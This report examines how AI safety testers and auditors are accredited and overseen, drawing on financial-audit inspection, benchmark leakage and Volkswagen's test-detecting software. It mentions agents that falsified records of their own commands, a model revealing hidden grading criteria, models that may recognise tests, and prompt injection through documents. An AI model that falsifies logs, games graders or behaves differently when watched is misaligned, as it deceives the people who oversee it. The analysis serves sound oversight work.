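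An alert is useful only if the Office has people who can follow it up. The amended Act says the Office should have adequate resources, and its preamble calls for enough permanent technical staff, but neither sets a staff number or a budget. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no resulting qualified alert or model evaluation.

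## Accrediting the testers: new AI schemes and the record of financial audit

Under the EU's Code of Practice, AI developers judge for themselves whether their outside evaluators are qualified. Other buyers of AI testing must also make this judgment, usually with less knowledge of the subject. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, founder of the AI audit firm BABL AI, complains that clients see impressive LinkedIn profiles but can't tell whether those people have ever done the work. Brown would build accreditation before anything else the field lacks.

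Two kinds of accreditation have recently become available, one for firms that attack AI systems to find security flaws and one for firms that certify how organisations manage AI. Both mainly serve ordinary businesses that build or use AI products. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious system for frontier developers, with an overseer modelled on the body that supervises American financial auditors.

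### Accreditation for firms that attack AI systems

CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, accredits cybersecurity companies. Many of them do penetration testing, in which a client pays a firm to try to break into its systems before criminals do. On 25 August 2026 CREST opened a scheme called Security Testing of AI. In *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, Tarre (2026) reports that CREST assesses a firm's expertise, the competence of its testers, its methods and tools, its quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. A firm must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

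The scheme covers the whole system around a model, including the developer's instructions to it, the documents it searches, the tools it can use and any software that acts on its answers. This breadth helps because a filter that works in the chat window may fail when an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. *Testing the testers*, from Compare the Cloud, points out that conventional penetration testers may never have encountered this kind of attack.

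A customer who hires an accredited firm to attack the weapons filter knows that CREST found the firm capable of such work, but not how hard the firm tried this time. CREST's announcement also mentions no pass mark for the system being tested. Testing the filter takes knowledge of weapons as well as security, and a firm that is good at stealing customer records through a chatbot may employ nobody who can tell whether the chatbot's answer about a nerve agent would work. SecureBio's specialists might be able to judge a similar answer about a virus, but they would need a penetration-testing accreditation to join the scheme.

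CREST's own members asked for the scheme, and its AI Working Group helped develop it. The members know the work, but because they sell it, they benefit from a standard they can comfortably meet. CREST could punish poor work afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that a related scheme from July, on how firms use AI in their own testing, falls under CREST's complaints and discipline process. If the August scheme does too, enforcement will depend heavily on who complains, and a customer who has just received a clean report rarely has a reason to.

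Singapore has planned a similar scheme. EDB Singapore's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it in May, with launch planned by the third quarter. The AI Verify Foundation, a government-owned non-profit, would run the scheme. It would check a firm's testing services against published guidelines and assess the firm's finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation would last 12 months and be free, so the foundation would not depend on fees from the firms it judges. However, the foundation also wants the industry to grow and plans to introduce accredited firms to customers.

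AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover later updates, newly emerging risks or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. CREST's scheme puts particular emphasis on such connections, so a buyer can't assume that testers accredited under the two schemes have looked at the same things.

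### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. Certifiers audit organisations against it. According to ISO (2025), a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific rules to the general ones certifiers already follow. National accreditation bodies can use this second standard to vet certifiers. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to accreditation by UKAS, the British accreditation body, and twelve more were applying. UKAS assessors were watching certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

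The final draft of ISO 42006, circulated in January 2025, bars certifiers from advising clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from doing clients' internal audits under another name. Certifiers may point out what could be better but may not recommend a specific solution. The draft also sets out how to decide the length of an audit, based partly on how many people work on the client's AI. This should make it harder to sell a large company a one-day audit, the kind of corner-cutting that ruined Gujarat's scheme.

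A certifier also needs staff who understand the client's type of AI, though it can spread that knowledge across a team. It needs insurance or a similar arrangement in proportion to the client's turnover, which might deter small certifiers from taking on a company the size of Google.

Even a careful audit under these rules may reveal little about how well a safeguard works. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a certifier's sales page, describes the certificate as proof of good "process governance". For the weapons filter, the auditor would check that someone is responsible for it, the company has assessed its risks and managers review the results. The auditor could confirm all of this without sending the filter any forbidden requests.

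The certificate may not cover the team that runs the filter. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. A developer could certify only its customer-service department and put the certificate on its home page, so readers need to check which departments it covers.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit of a frontier developer to state how much confidence it justifies, on a four-level scale. The levels apply to the weapons filter roughly as follows, though the cost estimates are very uncertain.

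| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months. Questions to several versions, with filters on and off | Standard attacks revealed no glaring weakness | Flaws that only sophisticated attacks reveal, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months. Partial view of the internals, test logs and interviews | The company's own tests hold up, and customers get the version it tested | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, and deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
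| 3: high | Several years. Full access to models, records and staff | No important change has gone unnoticed, and there are no large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous. Several separate teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | The same, even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

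The level describes the audit and not the safety of the product. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a filter is terrible.

Under the proposal, all frontier developers would start at the first level, and the most advanced would soon move to the second. Real examinations don't always fit a single level. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, it could see how the filters judged each message, which is more typical of level two. But it examined one family of models, probably over a few weeks, and did not audit the company.

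Higher levels cover more of the company because a correct finding about one system can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor might attack the public chatbot's filter for a month, find no weaknesses and never learn that one large customer has a version with the filter switched off. Even a perfect filter gives no protection if a thief copies the model and runs it without the filter.

#### Why the top two levels are out of reach

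At levels three and four, the auditor must show that the company has left out nothing important. This is very difficult when an engineer can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick.

One approach is to account for all of a company's computing, so that a secret training run would show up as a gap in the records. Reliable methods for this are still mostly research projects. Cryptographers can sometimes prove a claim about a system without revealing anything else about it, but the calculations are too slow to use at scale. Researchers have also run tests in which the tester and the developer keep their secrets from each other, though only on small models outside commercial use.

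A regulator could already use simpler methods, such as paying employees who report a hidden system or placing auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do with nuclear plants and the most important financial institutions. Brundage and colleagues think these methods could support a trial of level three but would not scale well, partly because each auditor would need intensive vetting. In January they thought level three might be ready in early 2027 and level four late that year, if large investments began soon.

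They also expected to have at least a few months before AI systems could make sophisticated plans to undermine an audit. But METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack had experimented with falsifying records of their own commands. An auditor who relies on a company's logs therefore now has to consider that a model may have altered them without the company knowing.

### Who would accredit and oversee these auditors

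The proposed accreditation has tiers. Candidates would first qualify in the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then could add endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. An organisation's accreditation would depend on its qualified staff and its quality controls. People without accreditation could do limited technical work on an audit, and academics could train as part-time auditors. This would suit AI better than CREST's scheme, where penetration testing is the only way in, because a biologist could qualify without learning penetration testing.

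A non-profit would oversee the auditors. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw accreditation, though governments would have the final say on its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people who might otherwise join an AI company. It might also have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, much like Gujarat's backchecks. California's agency, by contrast, will designate IVOs but has no duty to recheck their work.

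The model for this overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. Before the PCAOB, American accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another.

The Act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another partner after five years. But the firm can stay, so the new partner still has a reason to keep the client happy. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the PCAOB's record is some evidence of how well inspection works when the audited company pays the auditor.

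### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB inspects the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They don't redo the whole audit. By law, the board must publish a report on each inspection of a firm that audits public companies. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems, as it did for one firm (PCAOB, 2026).

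Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with too little evidence at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Those four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
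| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found that 46 percent of the audits inspected in 2023 fell short, as did 39 percent in 2024. Accountants have exams, licences and detailed rules, and their audits had been subject to inspection for two decades. Their record suggests that accreditation may not be enough to ensure quality.

The numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) also cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the audited company's accounts were wrong. An auditor who skips a check may still reach the right conclusion, much as a tester who tries only ten attacks may pass a filter that is in fact good.

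It is also hard to know whether a change in the rate reflects the auditors or the inspectors. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a rate of 12 percent for the four biggest firms in 2020. By 2022 it had risen to 26 percent. Auditors might have become careless during the pandemic, or inspectors might have become stricter.

#### Were the 2025 results too good?

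The same uncertainty applies to the sudden improvement in 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the results. If recent trends had continued, the four firms' combined rate would have been about 14 to 17 percent. Kramer calculates that luck alone would produce a drop this large about once in 14,000 times. That makes a lucky sample very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a change in how inspectors chose the audits.

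EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the board may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits that this is speculative. The board's new chairman and his chief of staff both used to work for EY, whose rate fell the most among the four firms. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board publishes it, and the four reports' dates span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The law keeps challenges confidential, so the public can't find out whether there were any.

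The inspectors were still finding faults. A third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton were deficient, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 percent of the audits of brokerage firms inspected in 2025. But these figures don't address Kramer's suspicion that the largest and most influential firms get special treatment.

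The board's political position makes the suspicion more plausible. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. Enforcement also fell. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year.

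### What an AI overseer could copy

PCAOB-style inspections could help in AI testing where backchecks like Gujarat's would struggle, because an inspector who reads a team's records doesn't need to know whether the team missed a jailbreak through leniency or bad luck. The inspector could check how many hours the team spent, which languages it tried, and how it counted vague or partial answers. If the team tried only well-known attacks in English and then reported that the filter was robust, its evidence didn't support its conclusion, whatever a second team finds.

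Inspectors can check testers' work only if there is a written standard for how much evidence is enough and testers keep their records. California will require registered auditors to keep theirs for ten years. Illinois lets developers forbid auditors from taking documents away, which could leave an inspector with few records to review.

There are so few frontier developers that an AI overseer could inspect every audit instead of a sample. The percentage of bad audits would mean little when one out of three is 33 percent, so the overseer should publish its criticisms of each audit in words. It should also publish how many findings its board changed after a challenge, and why. The PCAOB does not do this, so Kramer has to guess from the dates on the reports.

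Protecting an AI overseer from political pressure would be harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members, funding it from varied sources, and giving many of the seats to people from outside AI and auditing. Including outsiders is a good idea, but the United States seems very unlikely to let foreign governments help choose who supervises audits at its most valuable AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar oversight role to an official in the Department of Commerce, who would have less protection from a hostile administration than the PCAOB had.

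### Would early accreditation preserve weak methods?

If an accreditor requires testers to use today's methods, testers may still be using those methods after attackers have moved on to new ones. Brundage and colleagues share this concern, noting that traditional standards take years to update while AI can change within months, and that people who must meet a measure tend to focus on the measure instead of what it was supposed to show. If accreditation depends on running 300 standard requests, testers will run those requests, and developers will soon make sure their filters block them.

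They propose fixing the goals and leaving the methods open. The overseer might require auditors to attack a safeguard as a determined person would, without listing the attacks. Short accreditation terms would also help. Singapore's accreditation would last one year, compared with up to five under ISO/IEC 17011, and firms would have to meet any updated criteria to renew it.

But vague goals make an accreditor's job harder. Brown, who wants accreditation first, also describes AI assurance as "the Wild West" because no standard defines sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence evaluates AI products, told Fathom that she each time has to work out with the client what counts as good performance. An accreditor would have little basis for failing a tester if the tester and its client set the standard themselves.

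A practical exam would avoid part of this problem. The accreditor could give each applicant a chatbot with, say, ten planted weaknesses, some easy to find and some hard, and count how many the applicant finds. Applicants could use any method they liked, and the accreditor could plant different weaknesses every year. The exam wouldn't show how hard a tester works for a paying client, but it would exclude firms that can't do the work at all. Rules on record-keeping and conflicts of interest are also unlikely to go out of date quickly. Accreditors could start with these and wait to prescribe detailed test methods until there is better evidence about which ones work.

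Delaying accreditation also has drawbacks. Without it, large companies turn to one of a few well-known testing firms, according to Fathom, so a capable newcomer has trouble getting work. Established firms could also use the delay to make their own practices the standard. They might do the same inside an accreditor's working group, which is a reason to include people who don't sell testing.

### Experts with shares in the companies they examine

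Many of the people who know most about frontier AI have worked for a frontier developer and own shares in it. If an auditor owns $2 million of a developer's shares, a critical report that delays a product and lowers the share price by 5 percent would cost the auditor $100,000. Employees who leave a private company may also find it hard to sell their shares quickly.

Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all these people would leave too few auditors. They would bar whoever leads an audit from owning shares directly in the company, but let others on the team keep theirs if they disclose them. A recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. This is a reasonable compromise if the subcontractor's job is to suggest where the filter might be weak, because a colleague can test each suggestion. It is riskier if the subcontractor decides that part of the system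 needs no testing. The lead auditor could also be a figurehead for an expert with a conflict of interest who does the actual work. Brundage and colleagues think requiring the lead to sign the findings would help, as it has in financial auditing.

Disclosure is less useful against conflicts of interest over future jobs, since an auditor who hopes to join a developer next year has nothing to declare. The proposal includes waiting periods for people moving in either direction, with the caveat that long ones may be impractical while experts are so scarce. Even in financial audit, which has a far larger pool of qualified people, former EY staff hold two of the top jobs at the body that inspects EY.

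Audit firms also risk depending on one client for too much of their income. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. If all clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to stay under 15 percent and ten to stay within 10 percent, and that many frontier developers may not hire the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit for AI or having auditors also take on other kinds of clients.

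A strict limit on the share of a tester's revenue that comes from AI developers would favour large accounting and security firms over specialists who know more about attacking models, because the large firms would earn most of their revenue elsewhere. The large firms also have more consulting to sell, so they would be most affected by a rule like the one that followed Enron, which banned auditors from selling many consulting services to their audit clients. A specialist funded by donations, as METR is, would pass any test based on fees.

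## Keeping test questions secret: FrontierMath, AILuminate and China's question banks

Accreditation can show that a tester is competent, but even a competent tester gets a misleading result if the developer already knows the questions. Even without seeing the questions, a developer can gain an unfair advantage by entering many versions of a system and publishing only the best score.

### How a test loses its value

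Test questions often end up on the internet, where developers collect text to train their models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked questions in four base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models reproduced other questions from the same test, with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 percent of the problems in a programming test called HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of them. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9 percent.

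ERNIE had the best average score of the four models over 20 tests, at 85.2. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. But a model can benefit from a question it has seen without being able to recite it, so the researchers probably missed some leaks. The results don't show whether Baidu included the questions on purpose.

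A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8 percent of a set of 89 programming tasks but only 68.0 percent after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so such training might not explain the whole drop.

The marking scheme must be kept secret too. One task asked Kimi to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, without specifying how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked. An automatic judge found signs of knowledge about the hidden grading in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier model.

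### Choosing the best of 27 versions

On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that AI companies like to advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

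Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. In practice some versions are better than others, and a company may reasonably test several and release the best. But the site did not guarantee that the public could use the version in the ranking.

The big companies also saw more of the questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

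Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals, and they disclose this. They want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, rules that would also apply to Cohere.

Selective publication could be a bigger problem for safeguard tests, since few outsiders would know a test had taken place. A developer could have three testers attack its weapons filter under nondisclosure agreements and then publish only the mildest report. A public register that lists each test before it starts would make this much harder.

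### FrontierMath: who had seen the problems?

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. It seemed well protected because the problems were new and mostly unpublished. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved 2 percent.

Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and explained the company's access in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role without the company's permission. Epoch had asked for permission before the November announcement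 but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a reply in which Epoch described a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the institute should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

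None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The company also had a good reason not to, since its own researchers could no longer use a spoiled test to measure how capable their models were. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using the questions to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI staff denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development, but outsiders could not check this.

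The 50 problems with withheld solutions were meant to provide a check, but Epoch was still finalising them in January, too late to confirm o3's score when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI would also receive the problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Fifty problems is also a small sample. A model that can solve 25 percent of such problems would solve eight or fewer of the 50 (16 percent) about 9 percent of the time, so even a fall from 25 to 16 percent would be weak evidence that the first score was inflated.

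The contract did let Epoch test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, which is more freedom than OpenAI gives some safety testers. Epoch had also approached several other possible funders before it partnered with OpenAI. But a developer can pay for a test without owning the questions or seeing the answers, and a better contract would have separated funding from ownership and access.

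### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

AILuminate is a safety benchmark that MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, developed with help from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. It measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Developers may practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other secret and uses it for the official grade.

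Since prompts are assigned to the two sets at random, a system should do about equally well on both. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 10 of the 1,000 practice prompts about weapons and to 30 of the 1,000 hidden ones. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 500, so the developer has probably tuned the chatbot to the practice set.

The benchmark has changed since its launch but still has this division. The safety test had reached version 1.4 by October 2026, when Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) presented a companion test of how well models resist known jailbreaks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They report that the safety test has more than 24,000 prompts per language. Sources differ on how much of the practice set is public. MLCommons says on its website that all 12,000 practice prompts are, whereas Ghosh and colleagues say that a tenth are public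 and the rest are available on request.

MLCommons also keeps its grader secret. The grader is a group of AI models that decide whether each answer is acceptable. A developer with a copy could build it into its chatbot and block every answer the grader would reject. The chatbot would then get a perfect score but would still give dangerous answers that the grader failed to recognise.

Several rules protect the test from other kinds of gaming. Developers can't run the official test whenever they like, which prevents them from trying version after version. If they advertise a result, the product must have the same model, instructions and safety features as the system MLCommons tested. A developer that breaks the rules, even by accident, risks a permanent ban. But MLCommons relies partly on developers' declarations to detect violations, and a company that had secretly tuned its chatbot would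 be unlikely to declare it.

### China's monthly refresh

China's national standard for the safety of generative AI services relies more on the size and freshness of its question banks. State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Its annex of reference methods describes three banks, each of which needs an update at least once a month:

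- at least 2,000 questions that test for 31 kinds of risky content, from incitement to subvert the state to violations of privacy
- at least 500 questions the model should refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions the model should not refuse, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health

An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the first bank for human review of the answers and at least 1,000 for automatic checks. In each set, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The assessor also draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of the others.

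The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea. AILuminate counts only unacceptable answers, so a chatbot that refused everything would get the top grade. Maple and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. A test of the weapons filter should also include ordinary chemistry questions, or its engineers could pass by blocking the whole subject.

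The standard protects less well against tuning. It suggests that developers use a bank of test questions to improve their models and then retest them. It does not specify whether assessors will use the same bank. However, its instructions for building assessment banks cover size, subjects and updates, and do not require anyone to keep the questions from the model's engineers. Drawing questions at random would not help much if the engineers knew the bank, because a test of 1,000 questions could use half of it. Monthly updates would help more, but the standard sets no minimum number of new questions, so a developer could comply by replacing only a handful each month.

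Some of the companies the standard covers, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, helped to draft it. It is also a reference for authorities and outside assessors, who could build their own question banks and keep them secret. That would make the monthly updates much more valuable.

### Secret questions on the developer's servers

Testers usually reach a closed chatbot by sending requests to the developer's servers, which gives the developer a copy of every secret question. When AILuminate launched, insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that none of the tested models had advance knowledge of the prompts. That may not be true of a second test that reuses the prompts, because the developer's ordinary logs may contain all the questions, and the developer can often tell which account belongs to the tester.

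Ghosh and colleagues list this problem among more than 50 ways a benchmark can fail. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the list began as a set of "issues" with an early version of the benchmark and grew into BenchRisk, a method for scoring benchmarks. Possible remedies include keeping the prompts off developers' servers and getting the engineers to confirm that they will not record them.

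The cheapest remedy is a no-retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete the questions. A written contract that let the tester inspect the logs would be much better than the verbal promise Epoch got from OpenAI, but the tester could still miss a copy stored elsewhere. These agreements also conflict with the safeguards. Developers monitor requests to catch people who want weapons, and their monitors should record 300 forbidden requests from one account. If the developer turns off recording for the tester, it may also turn off part of the safeguards being tested.

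Alternatively, the tester can run the system in a controlled environment that the developer can't observe. This is fairly easy with open-weight models, and all eight models in the jailbreak benchmark were open-weight. The developer of a closed model would have to send the model, its most valuable secret, to someone else's computers, or both sides would need technology that hides the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. That technology isn't yet ready for commercial models. A copy run in a controlled environment may also lack the account monitoring and human reviewers that protect the real product.

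A tester doesn't need to trust the developer after a test if it assumes the developer has read every question and never uses those questions again. If it tests five developers on the same day, it can use one set of 300 requests for all of them before anyone has time to tune a filter. Four rounds a year would then take 1,200 requests, instead of 6,000 with a separate set for each developer. New questions make it harder to compare results over time, but the tester can repeat some old ones alongside them. A filter that does much better on the old questions has probably been tuned to them. AILuminate has reserve prompts for this purpose.

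Fresh questions still need to differ enough from the old ones. If every request follows the same template, a developer can train its filter to recognise it. Jailbreaks are even harder to reuse, because a tester normally reports them so that the developer can fix them, as AISI did with GPT-5.6.

Someone also has to look after the unused questions. A third party with no stake in the results could store them, release them to testers shortly before each test and record who has seen them. MLCommons does much of this for AILuminate, and its contracts with the companies that wrote the prompts forbid them from selling the same material elsewhere. However, employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped build the benchmark, so MLCommons should be able to show that nobody from a company under test can read the hidden prompts. MLCommons also listed regular internet searches for leaked prompts as a precaution,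 but had not adopted them in version 1.0.

For the weapons filter, single-use requests held by a third party look like the best option for now. They work with closed models and don't depend on a promise to delete anything. However, a model that has never seen the questions could still recognise from other clues that it is being tested.

### What outsiders need to see

Secrecy can also hide a bad test. Readers who see only the final score can't tell whether 40 of the 300 requests are so vague that a harmless answer counts as a failure, or whether all 300 are in English. Outsiders know that AILuminate's grader tends to mark acceptable answers as unacceptable, since MLCommons chose to publish the problem. Ghosh and colleagues accepted more of these mistakes to miss fewer dangerous answers, and Maple and colleagues found the same tendency among AI graders in 2026.

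Government institutes recognise the conflict. The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination, but advises capability testers to inspect the questions by hand where possible.

Canada's institute has published a case for "maximum transparency". According to AISI's summary, testers should clearly explain an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as questions about hacking or weapons of mass destruction and what they have learned about jailbreaks. Publishing those details could help attackers and spoil future tests.

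MLCommons follows a similar policy for its jailbreak benchmark. It publishes its method, the types of attack and the results, but withholds the exact prompts, templates and code. It shares the underlying evidence only with "authorized auditors and trusted researchers". This is a sensible compromise, but if MLCommons alone decides whom to trust, it could turn away its harshest critics. An accreditation body or regulator could instead appoint a reviewer to read the hidden prompts and publish an opinion on them without quoting any. The reviewer would have a duty of secrecy, as an Illinois auditor does, but the duty would protect the test rather than the developer.

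A published sample lets everyone else judge the questions too, provided it resembles the hidden set. AILuminate's public tenth contains about 1,200 prompts. If 5 percent of the whole pool were badly written, a random sample of that size should contain about 60 bad prompts, but one the owner picked by hand might contain none. FrontierMath's outside critics have less evidence, because Epoch can't share the commissioned problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

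Testers could also publish old questions once they stop using them. To prove that the published questions are the ones it used, a tester could release a digital fingerprint of the set before the test, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word. Requests for forbidden help are often safe to publish because the answers are what's dangerous. Jailbreak templates should stay secret as long as they work on any widely used system.

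Other facts can be public from the start without helping anyone cheat, such as the number of questions, the languages, the exact version of the system, the number of earlier attempts, who paid for the test and who had seen the questions. If its contract had allowed it, Epoch could have disclosed OpenAI's funding and access in November 2024 without revealing any problems.

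## Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the case for unannounced tests

Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the system can detect a test from other clues and behave better during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this for years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected an emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. About 11 million vehicles worldwide reportedly had the software.

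### How the cars passed

In a laboratory emissions test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Carmakers know the schedule in advance, and the wheels turn without anyone steering. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect a test, then switched the car to low-emission settings. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen eventually disclosed these settings to regulators as a second calibration, intended to run only during certification tests.

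The people who exposed Volkswagen's cheating weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers it hired at West Virginia University. The project award was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

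In spring 2013 the team put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, on highways and up and down hills. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, compared the results with the American limit for nitrogen oxides, about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

| | In the laboratory | On the road |
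|---|---|---|
| Car A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Car B | Under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Car C | No laboratory test | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly route |

The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. The team had checked all three cars for faults and found none. The engines were also warm at the start of each drive, which normally lowers emissions.

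High readings on the road didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Car C also failed badly on hills. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, yet stayed within it on flat stretches with the cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The best clue was that the two cars that did so badly on the road had easily passed on rollers in the laboratory.

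Regulators still needed more than 15 months to get an explanation. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, and its engineers admitted to the software on 3 September 2015. American law already banned such software and required a certificate for every car sold, so the rules were adequate, but regulators had no routine test that the software couldn't detect.

### What regulators changed

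On 25 September 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers in writing that it was adding tests designed to find software like Volkswagen's. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reprints the announcement. The agency declined to tell carmakers what the new tests would involve.

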